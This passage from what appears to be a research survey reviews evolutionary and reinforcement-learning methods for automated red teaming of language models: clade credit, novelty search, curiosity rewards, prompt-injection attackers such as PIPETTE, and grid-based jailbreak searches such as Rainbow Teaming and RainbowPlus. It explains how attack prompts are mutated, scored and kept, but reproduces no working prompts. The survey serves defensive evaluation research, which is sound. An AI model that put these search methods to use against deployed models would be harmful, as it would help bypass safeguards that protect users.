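All three systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. On a subset of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the agent's score from 40% to 56.7% in 517 CPU hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% in 1,231 CPU hours. SICA reached 50% before repeated errors stopped it. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4% respectively.

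The lead in accuracy is small. On 60 tasks, the scores of 56.7% and 53.3% correspond to 34 and 32 tasks solved. The lead on Polyglot was probably two tasks as well, because the percentages there all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 59. The saving in time is much larger, but Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to running edits and tests in parallel. Testing agents one task at a time may also have contributed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clade rule contributed by itself.

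The later *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) got a similar result without clade credit. Its program chose parents using a language model's comparisons of the code of pairs of agents and scores on a fixed set of tasks, with a penalty for agents it had already chosen often. The system reached 31.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark in 224 CPU-hours, against the 347 hours reported for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Fu and colleagues object that the older system tests agents on random tasks, so an agent that happens to get easy ones looks better than it is. Pooling results across a clade reduces the effect of this luck, but only once the clade has had enough tests.

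Other researchers kept the clade rule but changed how agents edit themselves. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can compare its failures on several tasks before it edits itself, or study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. This raised a newer model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%, so the scores from the 2025 system are out of date. When an agent learns from another lineage, the new agent joins only one of the two lineages, so the other gets no credit for its help, much as happens when GPTFuzzer merges two templates.

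### Discounting distant descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives a test of a great-grandchild the same weight as a test of the agent itself. *Beyond the Node* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) argues that this is a mistake when a language model keeps rewriting the candidates. After several rewrites, little of the ancestor's logic may be left, and a success may be due almost entirely to recent edits. The paper's system, Clade-AHD, searches for short programs that solve problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. It multiplies the evidence from a descendant d generations away by λ^d, with λ = 0.8, so a grandchild's result counts for 64% of its full value and a result from ten generations away counts for about 11%.

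Distant generations can still matter with a discount of this size, because they may contain many more descendants. If every program had two children, the children's results would have a combined weight of 1.6, the grandchildren's 2.56 and the great-grandchildren's about 4.1. To keep later generations from dominating, λ has to be less than one divided by the average number of children.

When Lai and colleagues removed the discount, routes through 50 cities became 4.95% worse, and results on a problem of packing 100 items became 0.143% worse. These are averages of three runs, without a measure of spread. The routes worsened more when they removed the rule that abandons weak clades (7.75%) or the gradual shift towards less random choices (6.66%). The only other values of λ they tried were 0.5 and 0. At 0, which removes inherited credit altogether, the search converged too early.

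The published algorithm makes the ablation harder to interpret. After each test, it adds the new score in full to every ancestor's record. It later adds up those records again with the discount. As a result, a child's score counts 1.8 times towards its parent's rating and a grandchild's counts 2.44 times towards its grandparent's, so distant descendants count for more than near ones. If the experiments used this algorithm as published, the ablation didn't test the discount that the text describes.

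Clade-AHD also had mixed results against an earlier tree search that rates programs individually. Its routes were shorter for 100 cities (9.2% longer than the optimum, against 11.8%) and for 200 cities, but slightly longer for 50. The two systems differ in several other ways, so this is only weak evidence for clade credit.

### What carries over to red teaming

None of these studies tested clade credit in red teaming. The closest evidence is GPTFuzzer's inconclusive comparison between crediting all ancestors and crediting only the parent.

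One argument for the Huxley-Gödel Machine doesn't apply to prompts. A coding agent edits itself, so an ancestor can pass on a better ability to make edits. In most red-teaming systems, a separate language model does the editing, and a prompt passes on only its text. Clade-AHD is a closer comparison because a separate model writes its programs too.

Pooling results could reduce noise. If a prompt succeeds about half the time, 20 tests give its success rate a standard error of 11 percentage points. With 60 tests spread over a clade, the error falls to 6.5 points, but the rate is then an average over several prompts. Pooling doesn't remove a judge's systematic errors. If the judge wrongly flags a certain kind of harmless response, it will probably also flag the responses to near-copies of the prompt that produced it, and each false positive will add to the ancestor's credit.

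The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, uses clade credit but replaces its automated evaluators with better ones during the search. When they kept an old evaluator's scores, the new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents. Erasing those scores and recalculating the clade ratings let the new evaluator change the direction of the search. A red team that improves its judge partway through would similarly have to rescore old responses or discard their credit.

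The larger difficulty is that coding-agent developers need one excellent agent, while a red team needs many different failures. CMP is defined by the best member of a clade, and its estimate rises with every success, new or not. Suppose two prompts, X and Y, have had 30 children each. X had 27 successful children, but all showed the same failure, and only two entered the archive. Y had 12 successful children, each in a previously empty cell.

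| Prompt | Successful children | Children that entered the archive | Success rate | Curiosity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27 of 30 | 2 | 90% | 2 − 0.5 × 28 = −12 |
| Y | 12 of 30 | 12 | 40% | 12 − 0.5 × 18 = 3 |

With these results, Thompson sampling on success would almost always choose X and use more of the budget on a known failure, whereas the curiosity score favours Y. If Y's next six children added nothing to the archive, its score would fall back to 0 and the search would move on to other parents.

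A red team could combine the two approaches by pooling results over a clade but counting a test as a success only when it finds a failure that fills an empty cell or improves on the one already in its cell. A weak ancestor could then earn credit when its descendants reached a new area several generations later. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cully and Demiris tested this combination. The credit would have to expire, because a clade that filled ten cells early would otherwise keep its high rating after it had stopped filling new ones.

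The curiosity score would also need to change. In an ordinary archive, any candidate can enter an empty cell, even with a very low score. Parents could then earn credit for harmless prompts on new topics, and the search would fill the archive without finding more failures. To prevent this, the program could give credit only when the judge records a failure.

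## Novelty search: the maze experiment and its use on language models

Ancestor credit can help a low-scoring candidate only after the search has tested its descendants. Novelty search avoids this wait by ignoring the score and selecting the candidates that behave least like earlier ones. It uses the goal only to check whether a candidate has reached it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) showed, using a simulated robot in a maze, that this can work far better than selecting for progress towards the goal. Whether it suits red teaming depends on what counts as behaving differently, and on whether selecting by a judge's scores steers the search away from successful attacks.

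### The maze experiment

The robot had to reach a goal within a fixed time. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four others indicated the direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into movement. Lehman and Stanley evolved the network with NEAT, a method that starts from simple networks and gradually adds connections.

Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting which networks to vary. The first used fitness, defined as a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. Without walls, rising fitness would have led straight to the goal, but both mazes had dead ends close to it. In the hard maze, the correct route first passed through areas with much lower fitness than the dead ends. The second method rewarded robots for finishing where few others had finished. The third gave every robot a random score.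 Each run on these two mazes tested up to 250,000 robots. They also ran the first two methods on a version of the hard maze with two walls removed, so that robots could leave it.

| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze, two walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

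On the medium maze, fitness selection needed about 56,000 robots on average to find a solution, and novelty selection needed about 18,000. On the hard maze, selecting for fitness did no better than selecting on a random score. NEAT already keeps the networks varied by shielding unusual structures from competition with the rest of the population, but the search also needed variety in where the robots went to escape the dead ends.

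### The novelty score

A robot's novelty is its average distance from the k most similar earlier behaviours:

novelty(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x, taken from the current population and from an archive of robots that were highly novel when they appeared. A robot's behaviour was the point where it finished in the maze, and dist was the squared straight-line distance between two such points.

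Suppose k is 2, the goal is at (10, 10), and earlier robots finished at (1, 1), (8, 8), (8, 9) and (9, 8). The last three positions are in a dead end beside the goal. Three more robots then finish, one after another.

| New robot | Finishing point | Distance to goal | Squared distances to the two nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | (9, 9) | 1.4 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| R2 | (2, 6) | 8.9 | 26 and 40 | 33 |
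| R3 | (3, 6) | 8.1 | 1 and 29 | 15 |

Fitness selection would choose R1, which is in the same dead end as its predecessors, while novelty selection would choose R2. R3 finishes next to R2 and gets less than half of R2's score, and a fourth robot at (2, 7) would get only 1.5. The reward for reaching an area shrinks as robots fill it, so novelty selection starts to favor robots that finish elsewhere.

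### Too many ways to be different

The main objection to novelty search is that most differences are useless, and a search that rewards all of them may never reach the few that matter. In the maze with missing walls, for example, robots could score as novel by wandering off in slightly different directions outside the maze, without learning to get round a wall, and novelty search's success rate fell from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100. But fitness selection did no better there, so the result does not support returning to fitness alone.

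Novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly when Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 points along its route instead of its finishing point, so a large space of behaviours was not enough to make it fail. It did much worse, with 11 successes in 40 runs, when they described each robot only by its fitness. Robots in different parts of the maze then counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal. A red team would have the same problem if it used the judge's score as the behaviour, because unrelated responses can get the same score.

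One reply to the objection is to set a minimal criterion, a standard that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. A red team could require the judge's score to exceed a threshold. This keeps out harmless prompts on new topics, but it can also exclude useful ancestors. With a threshold of 0.2, the search would give no novelty reward to seed D from the first section, which scored 0.15 and was two edits away from a serious failure.

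Another reply is to reward both novelty and quality. The simplest way is a weighted sum, which requires choosing the weights. Novelty search with local competition, which Lehman and Stanley also introduced in 2011, gives each candidate a novelty score and ranks its quality only against its nearest neighbours. A weak candidate can then survive in an empty area, but a near-copy of a strong one has to beat the original.

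Qiao and colleagues use this second approach in EvoFlint. They divide attack plans by risk category and compare plans within a category by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. A plan enters the archive if no existing plan beats it on both novelty and local rank. After five generations against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the archive held 39 plans. Against GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, EvoFlint succeeded on 59.7% of the test questions, while the best of six rival methods reached 17.4%. But EvoFlint also shares lessons about the target between lineages and edits plans using full transcripts. They did not test the system without novelty, so how much novelty contributed is unknown.

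### What counts as behaviour for a language model

In the maze experiment, the neural network was clearly separate from the robot's finishing point. In red teaming, the prompt corresponds to the network, and the target's response corresponds to what the robot did. Many red-teaming systems nevertheless measure the novelty of prompts, which are easy to compare without querying the target. Two differently worded prompts may then both count as novel even if they expose the same failure.

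The target's response is closer to behaviour in Lehman and Stanley's sense, but its wording varies with the topic and with random sampling. The type of failure is closest to what developers need to know, but using it requires a classifier to recognise each type, and a fixed list of types leaves out failures that nobody expected.

Rules based on wording are the easiest to satisfy without finding anything new. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a system that rejects any prompt identical to a known one, ignoring punctuation, spacing and capitalization. The system checks prompts before sending them to the target, so duplicates use no target queries, but changing one word is enough to pass the check.

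Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between embeddings of attack prompts, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In one comparison, prompts with the same harmful goal and the same strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered the average to 0.65, while changing the goal lowered it to 0.35. A search that maximises embedding distance can therefore collect prompts on many topics that all use the same strategy.

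### Curiosity-driven red teaming

The best-known use of novelty rewards in red teaming comes from Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. Their method is not evolutionary. Like Perez and colleagues, they trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, but their reward has four parts:

reward = judge's score − β × (departure from the original model) + entropy bonus + novelty

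The second part keeps the prompts close to natural language, and the entropy bonus encourages randomness. The novelty part has two terms. One penalises word sequences that appeared in earlier prompts, and the other penalises similarity to the embeddings of earlier prompts. The maze score uses only the nearest neighbours, but the published formula for the embedding term adds up similarity to all earlier prompts, so one near-copy in a long history has little effect on it.

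The attacker was GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, and the judge was a toxicity classifier. Against a target that continued movie reviews, the method got toxic responses about as often as ordinary reinforcement learning, but its prompts were much more varied. Against two models that followed instructions, it got toxic responses more often and its prompts were again more varied. Hong and colleagues ran each comparison three times. The entropy bonus alone had little effect on variety, and making the attacker's word choice more random helped less than the novelty terms did.

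These results show that novelty rewards can keep an attacker from repeating itself. They are weaker evidence that the attacker finds more kinds of failure, because Hong and colleagues measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance between prompts, the same quantities their method rewards. A rival method that rewarded varied responses from the target scored lower on these measures, as expected.

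The most cited result concerns Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. Its developers had reported no toxic responses on a standard set of prompts, but Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that led it to give responses the classifier rated as toxic. However, the four examples in the main text are harmless questions, about topics such as medicine and college football, which the model answered with polite and rather confused corrections. The classifier gave these answers toxicity probabilities between 51% and 94%, so some of the 196 are false alarms, and possibly many. Novelty rewards can make this problem worse, since each new way of triggering a false alarm gets a novelty bonus on top of the classifier's score.

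### Rewarding new strategies instead of new wording

Newer systems try to measure novelty in how an attack works. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that hide instructions in documents or web pages that AI agents read. An earlier attacker, RL-Hammer, earned its diversity bonus by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text, while repeating the same strategy.

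He and colleagues also tested whether a more successful attacker provides better training material for the target. Against one small model, an attacker called PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Yet after retraining on PISmith's attacks, the model failed on 47.5% of the test tasks under the strongest new attack, compared with 27.5% after retraining on RL-Hammer's. Retraining on PISmith's attacks produced the less robust model in three of four such comparisons. However, most of the evidence comes from the first comparison, because there were only 40 test tasks and the differences in the other three amount to one or two tasks each.

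PIPETTE's attacker earns a reward for novelty only when an attack succeeds:

novelty reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack)

Each attack's success is scored as 0 or 1. A language model extracts the strategies from earlier attacks and grades how fully they explain the new one, so a reworded old attack should receive almost no reward. He and colleagues then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the collected strategies explained a set of attacks from another source. The score reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on two small models, while RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.20 and 0.35.

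Song and colleagues keep embeddings but remove the part that identifies the harmful goal. Part of their reward then depends on the average distance to the nearest earlier attacks, which is Lehman and Stanley's score with a different measure of distance. An attack earns this part only if its effectiveness exceeds a threshold, as under a minimal criterion. A separate reward favours strategies that are rare in the rest of the batch. Against three recent models, their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest rival. They counted strategies using a different list from the one used in training, so the count is better evidence of variety than a distance between prompts. Both systems train their attackers by reinforcement learning, and neither result tests evolutionary search.

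Another difficulty is that a novelty reward can't do much if the model that writes the variants keeps returning to the same ideas, because an evolutionary search can select only from the variants it produces. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), language models repeatedly edited small computer programs in 150 chains of 300 steps, and 71% of the chains produced fewer than 100 different programs. The number depended greatly on the instructions given to the model. One of the worst sets of instructions produced fewer than 10 different programs in a chain, and one of the best produced more than 250. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports a similar problem in red teaming. Its measure of novelty fell from 0.675 to 0.233 within four rounds. A new template raised it to 0.575, but it fell back to 0.233 one round later.

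### Whether red-teaming landscapes are deceptive

Novelty search did so well in the hard maze because selecting for fitness led robots into dead ends. If a judge's scores usually point towards real failures, a search that ignores them wastes queries.

Studies of other tasks show that the landscape varies. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) found many separate peaks in a search for prompts that help a small model classify text. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) also found many local peaks, with large differences between tasks and models. *SAGE* (2026) measured how quickly differences in accuracy grow as prompts become less alike. On one of three tasks, accuracies stayed related over a range almost four times as long as on the other two, which suggests a smooth landscape. None of these studies covers red teaming, and having many peaks does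 not by itself make a landscape deceptive.

The red-teaming evidence is mostly indirect. Failed seeds had successful descendants in GPTFuzzer, and low-scoring parents sometimes had great influence in Whitacre's numerical experiments. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs that carry out attacks, starting from 47 published methods. Revision improved 44 of them and raised one method's success rate from 0.5% to 60.5%. The starting average was 18.8%, so a search that kept only the best programs would probably have discarded that one. When RedDarwin combines two programs, it favours parents whose earlier offspring succeeded, regardless of the parents' own scores.

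But RedDarwin keeps a revised program only if it scores higher than the one it came from. Every retained step therefore raised the score, so these steps are not evidence of deception. The search had to give the weak program a chance to be revised, but it did not have to accept lower scores.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) suggests that flat landscapes are a more common problem than deceptive ones. It argues that a judge that returns only pass or fail makes the search nearly random. Its researchers tried one algorithm with a MAP-Elites archive and another with a simple population, and they doubt that the choice affects success much. A strongly deceptive landscape should have favoured the archive, although one method could still reach particular failures that the other cannot, even if their success rates are similar.

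### A test for deception

A more direct test would measure how often successful prompts descend from ancestors that scored below their contemporaries. The program would record the parents, generation and score of every candidate, including discarded ones. For each distinct failure, it would trace the lineage back to a seed and rank each ancestor against the other candidates of its generation. None of the red-teaming studies described here reports this measurement.

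The raw count would be misleading, because long lineages nearly always include a weak member. If the ranks were random, a lineage with five ancestors would have a 97% chance of including at least one from the lower half. The count therefore needs to be compared with the count for unsuccessful lineages of the same length. Each ancestor also needs to be tested repeatedly, since a good prompt can score badly by chance.

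A search that selects parents strictly by score gives weak candidates no children, so its records would show few weak ancestors even in a deceptive landscape. At least part of the budget should therefore go to parents chosen at random. The records could also help distinguish a deceptive landscape from a flat one. The ancestors of a successful prompt would score lower than their contemporaries in a deceptive landscape and tie with them in a flat one.

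Even a clear excess of low-scoring ancestors would not show that selecting for fitness misleads the search, because high scorers might have led to the same failures. Researchers would also have to run fitness, novelty and random selection from the same seeds with the same number of queries. A positive result would resemble the one from the hard maze, where fitness did no better than random selection and novelty did far better than both.

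The choice of seeds could matter more than the selection method. *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) uses evolution to examine what safety training missed in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 model. Its program builds prompts from phrases, short blocks of text, separators and instructions, without using a language model. Blocks that repeatedly score well are added to the pool. Six experiments differed only in the starting pool. A curated pool of 5,000 tokens, the small units of text that a model reads, produced 40 such blocks and covered 53.3% of one category of attack, while a random pool of the same size produced no such blocks.

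The random pool may have put the search on a plateau where nothing scored well enough to build on, or its scores may have led the search away from useful combinations. The counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, but they show that a test for deception should use several starting pools, since a landscape that seems too hard to search from one pool may be easy to search from another.

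## Rainbow Teaming: keeping the best prompt in each cell of a grid

Novelty search needs a measure of distance, and a poor one rewards trivial differences. MAP-Elites uses a grid instead. The user chooses the features that should vary and divides each into ranges or categories, and the program looks for the best candidate in every combination. Rainbow Teaming applied this kind of search to red teaming in 2024, and three later systems each changed a different part of it.

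### MAP-Elites step by step

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) illustrates the algorithm with a search for fast robots of every height and weight. Each combination of a height range and a weight range is a cell, and the grid of cells is the archive. The fastest robot found so far in a cell is that cell's elite.

1. The program generates random designs and measures the speed, height and weight of each.
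2. It puts each design in the cell that matches its height and weight. If several designs belong in one cell, it keeps the fastest.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the elite there.
4. It tests the copy. The copy's own height and weight decide which cell it belongs in.
5. If that cell is empty, or if the copy is faster than the elite there, the copy becomes the new elite. Otherwise the program discards it. Then the program returns to step 3.

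A copy can land in a cell far from its parent's, so a mediocre light robot may be one change away from the best heavy one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches for one cell at a time. Some cells may stay empty, either because no such robot can exist or because the search failed to find it, and the archive alone doesn't show which.

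### Rainbow Teaming's version

Samvelyan and colleagues used ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and slang, for an archive of 100 cells. The language model Llama 2 70B wrote the first prompts from scratch and also served as the mutator, which writes the variants, and as the judge. Each round has five steps.

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, with the same chance for every elite.
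2. It picks a target cell, favouring cells whose elites have low fitness. Fitness here is the probability, according to a safety classifier called Llama Guard, that the response is unsafe.
3. The mutator rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the target cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
4. The program measures how much the new prompt's wording overlaps with its parent's, using a score called BLEU that runs from 0 to 1. It discards prompts that are too similar, with a limit of 0.6. This removed about 24% of them.
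5. The target answers the new prompt. The judge compares this response with the one that the cell's elite produced and decides which is more harmful. It does so several times and in both orders, because language models can favour whichever response comes first. If the newcomer wins the majority, it replaces the elite.

MAP-Elites measures a candidate and then finds its cell, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before writing the prompt. Choosing first removes the need for a classifier to sort the prompts and stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories. But the program doesn't check that the new prompt fits the cell, so if the mutator ignores the requested style, the program still files the prompt under that style.

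### One replacement

The grid below has two risk categories and three attack styles. E1 to E6 are the elites, and the numbers are their fitness values, which are invented.

| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 1 | E1 0.90 | E2 0.75 | E3 0.60 |
| Risk 2 | E4 0.15 | E5 0.80 | E6 0.40 |

For choosing the target cell, Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, a successor to Rainbow Teaming, give each cell a weight:

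weight = e^((1 − fitness) / T)

With T = 0.1, the value both systems use, E4's cell has a 91% chance of selection. Suppose the program picks it and draws E2 as the parent. The mutator rewrites E2 for Risk 2 and then in Style 1. The result, N, has a BLEU score of 0.35 against E2, so it passes the filter. The judge prefers N's response to E4's in three of four comparisons. The program deletes E4, puts N in its cell, and leaves E2 where it was.

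N's fitness of 0.45 is lower than that of four of the other elites, but N only had to beat E4. E6's cell is the most likely target in the next round, with a 56% chance.

The formula directs attempts away from cells that already contain a strong attack, but it can waste them on cells that never improve. If ten cells of a 110-cell archive stayed at 0 and the other 100 reached 0.95, more than 99% of further attempts would go to those ten.

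### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the 100 archived prompts successful against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and 98% against two less guarded models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the final prompt in each cell. Each round handled a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run produced at least 32,000 candidates.

The automated judges mostly agreed with humans. On 100 responses, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 81% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (83%). In a separate experiment on help with cyberattacks, an automated judge marked every archived prompt as successful, while human experts confirmed 80% to 94% of them.

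The high success rates also depend on the freedom to choose any harmful topic within a broad category. When Samvelyan and colleagues aimed the system at 100 specific behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public test set, it produced 1,000 prompts, and they tried each one four times. The prompts succeeded on only 7 of the 100 behaviours according to JailbreakBench's own classifier, and on 41 according to Llama Guard. PAIR, a method that keeps revising attempts at one given goal, succeeded on 1 and 11 with the same mutator and judges. The two methods probably had different budgets, since PAIR wrote 2,000 prompts in all, while Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 were the ones kept from a longer search.

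Two simpler baselines are a fairer test of the archive because they change only where the parent comes from. One ignored the archive and wrote every new prompt from scratch, and the other varied each elite only within its own cell. Rainbow Teaming beat both against Llama 2 7B Chat, so it helped to reuse earlier prompts and to move them between cells. In an experiment that searched for trivia questions a small model answers wrongly, writing from scratch filled 90% of the cells with an average fitness of 0.79, while Rainbow Teaming filled 97% with an average of 0.91.

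On average, prompts were about half as successful against other models as against the one they had evolved on. Prompts evolved on Llama 2 succeeded against the other four models between 48% and 67% of the time, but those evolved on Mistral succeeded against Llama 2 only 1% of the time. A prompt counted as successful if any of four responses was unsafe.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the prompts as training data. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B Chat, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the archives and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate on those three fell from 92% to 0.3%, with little change in the model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics. But the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. A new search against the retrained model reached a 39% success rate, which is much lower than 92% but means the model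 still had many failures that the training had not fixed.

### How far the grid prevents a takeover

In the five-seed example from the first section, all candidates competed for the same five places, and A's descendants took all of them. On a grid, a descendant of A can remove D only by beating it in D's cell. Until then, D can still be chosen as a parent, and since the program draws parents evenly, D has as many children on average as the highest-scoring elite.

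D's weak children don't have the same protection. D scored 0.15 and its child D1 scored 0.12, so D1 would survive only in an empty cell or one whose elite scored even lower. If the program aimed D1 at a cell with a stronger elite, it would discard D1 and never reach D11.

The prompts in different cells of the grid can all descend from the same ancestor. Rainbow Teaming rewrites its elites for other cells, so A's descendants could fill one cell after another until every prompt in the archive was adapted from A. The similarity filter only partly prevents this, because it compares a child with its parent and not with the other elites. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells. Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of prompts in a collection overlaps, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

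Elites in this kind of search may normally be similar to one another. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that elites from different cells probably have much in common and occupy only part of the space of possible solutions, even when their behaviour covers the whole grid.

The design has three other limits. Each cell holds one prompt, so if the target has two unrelated weaknesses in the same category and style, the archive keeps evidence of only one. People must choose the categories in advance, and the search never aims at failures that fit none of them. The way the archive groups weaknesses also depends on that choice. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, for example, sorts attacks by strategy and by how they encode the text.

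Rainbow Teaming also gives no credit to ancestors. When N replaced E4, N's parent, E2, received none. An elite whose children have taken ten cells is no more likely to become a parent than one whose children have all failed. The curiosity score that Cully and Demiris proposed for archives would distinguish between them.

### Ruby Teaming: a memory for each cell

When a new prompt wins a cell in Rainbow Teaming, the program deletes the old elite, so the mutator can't learn from it. Ruby Teaming, by Toh and colleagues, adds a memory that stores the last three winning prompts for each cell, along with a short critique of how well each one drew out a harmful response. The mutator reads these prompts and critiques before it rewrites a parent in the target cell's attack style.

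This memory differs from inherited credit. It belongs to the cell, and the parent usually comes from another cell, so the three stored prompts need not be ancestors of the new one. They influence how the mutator writes the new prompt but not which elite becomes a parent.

Toh and colleagues tested Ruby Teaming and Rainbow Teaming against Llama 2 7B Chat, with 110 cells and 3,000 rounds. Ruby Teaming ended with successful prompts in 81 cells (74%) and Rainbow Teaming in 59 (54%). Two of the eleven risk categories account for 13 of the 22 additional successes. In specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, Ruby Teaming succeeded in 7 of 10 cells and Rainbow Teaming in none. In privacy, Ruby Teaming succeeded in 9 of 10 and Rainbow Teaming in 3.

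The comparison is mostly fair, since it used the same target and the same final judge, Llama Guard 2, and the critiques needed no extra queries to the target. But the Rainbow Teaming baseline was much weaker than the original, which had reached about 92% on the same target. Toh and colleagues could not reproduce that result and attribute the difference mainly to their mutator, which was a tenth the size of the original's, and a memory may help less when the mutator is stronger.

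They also don't report how much results varied between runs. After 1,000 rounds, the success rate was 62% with a memory of two prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. The 16-point drop from three prompts to four has no obvious explanation. If chance explains part of it, the 20-point gain over Rainbow Teaming is less certain too.

### RainbowPlus: many prompts in each cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes the limit of one prompt per cell. In each round, its program makes 20 variants of a parent, drops those that are too similar and scores the rest. The score is the probability, according to a small version of Llama Guard, that the response is unsafe. The program adds every variant that scores above 0.6 to the target cell and keeps the prompts already there. Because the score is a number, the program doesn't have to compare each new prompt with all the others in its cell.

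Against Ministral 8B, a 2024 model, RainbowPlus collected about 10,400 prompts in 1,000 rounds, while Rainbow Teaming kept 100. For a closer comparison of success rates, Dang and colleagues also picked one prompt from each cell, either the median or the highest scorer. The table gives the results for searches that started from the same public dataset.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, all prompts | Median prompt per cell | Best prompt per cell |
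|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 71.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 83.3% | 77.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 79.1% | 77.2% | 91.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.4% | 87.4% | 91.7% | 95.6% |

The paper's headline figure, 95.55% against 54.36%, uses the best prompt from each cell, which on Ministral is the best of about a hundred. The median column doesn't benefit from this selection and still shows a large lead.

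The two systems' budgets are unequal in both columns. They ran for the same number of rounds, but RainbowPlus made 20 variants in each round, while Rainbow Teaming's published loop makes one from each parent. The mutator had only 3 billion parameters, which may have weakened the Rainbow Teaming baseline, as in the Ruby Teaming experiment.

The choice of judge may also favour RainbowPlus. It selects prompts with one version of Llama Guard, and a larger version of the same classifier measures the final success rate. When Samvelyan and colleagues selected prompts by Llama Guard's score instead of by comparison, the success rate rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4. This suggests that the search was finding prompts that exploited the classifier's errors. Measuring the final success rate with a judge from another model family would show how much of RainbowPlus's lead is real.

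Larger cells may also let a successful family of prompts dominate the search again. Dang and colleagues describe choosing uniformly among the stored prompts. If that means every prompt has the same chance, a cell with 1,000 prompts will supply a hundred times as many parents as a cell with 10. Giving every cell an equal chance would prevent one family from dominating in this way.

On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus had an average attack success rate of 81.1% over 12 models, and its strongest rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, averaged 77.2%. Nearly all of this lead came from one old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without which the averages are 81.3% and 80.9%. Dang and colleagues took AutoDAN-Turbo's results on the ten open models from earlier papers, so judges and budgets may differ. They ran both methods themselves only on two OpenAI models. RainbowPlus was slightly ahead on GPT-4o Mini,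 with 29.0% against 26.8%, and far behind on the newer GPT-4.1 Nano, with 6.0% against 20.5%.

### Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming: several specialised attackers

The systems described so far evolve prompts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained attacker models instead. Their system, QDRT, has four attackers, all based on GPT-2, and a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles. Each attacker specialises in some of the styles. Every 400 training steps, the program checks which styles each attacker produces most often and reassigns the styles accordingly.

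In each training step, an attacker receives a target cell and writes a prompt for it. Its reward is

reward = P(category) × P(style) × harm score

where the two probabilities measure how well the attack fits the requested cell, according to judge models. Suppose a response has a harm score of 0.8 and fits the category with probability 0.9. If the prompt fits the requested style with probability 0.9 as well, the reward is 0.65. If it mostly ignores the style and fits with probability 0.2, the reward is 0.14. QDRT thus checks what Rainbow Teaming takes for granted. It also stores successful prompts in a grid, several to a cell, and reuses them in training.

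Wang and colleagues report coverage, which is the share of the 154 cells that contain a prompt, and a QD-Score, which is the sum of the harm scores of the best prompt in each cell. In the table, GFlowNets is an earlier method that trains a single attacker to produce varied prompts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: QD-Score, coverage | Gemma 2 9B: QD-Score, coverage | Qwen2.5 7B: QD-Score, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
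| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5, 58% | 74.8, 82% | 64.6, 54% |
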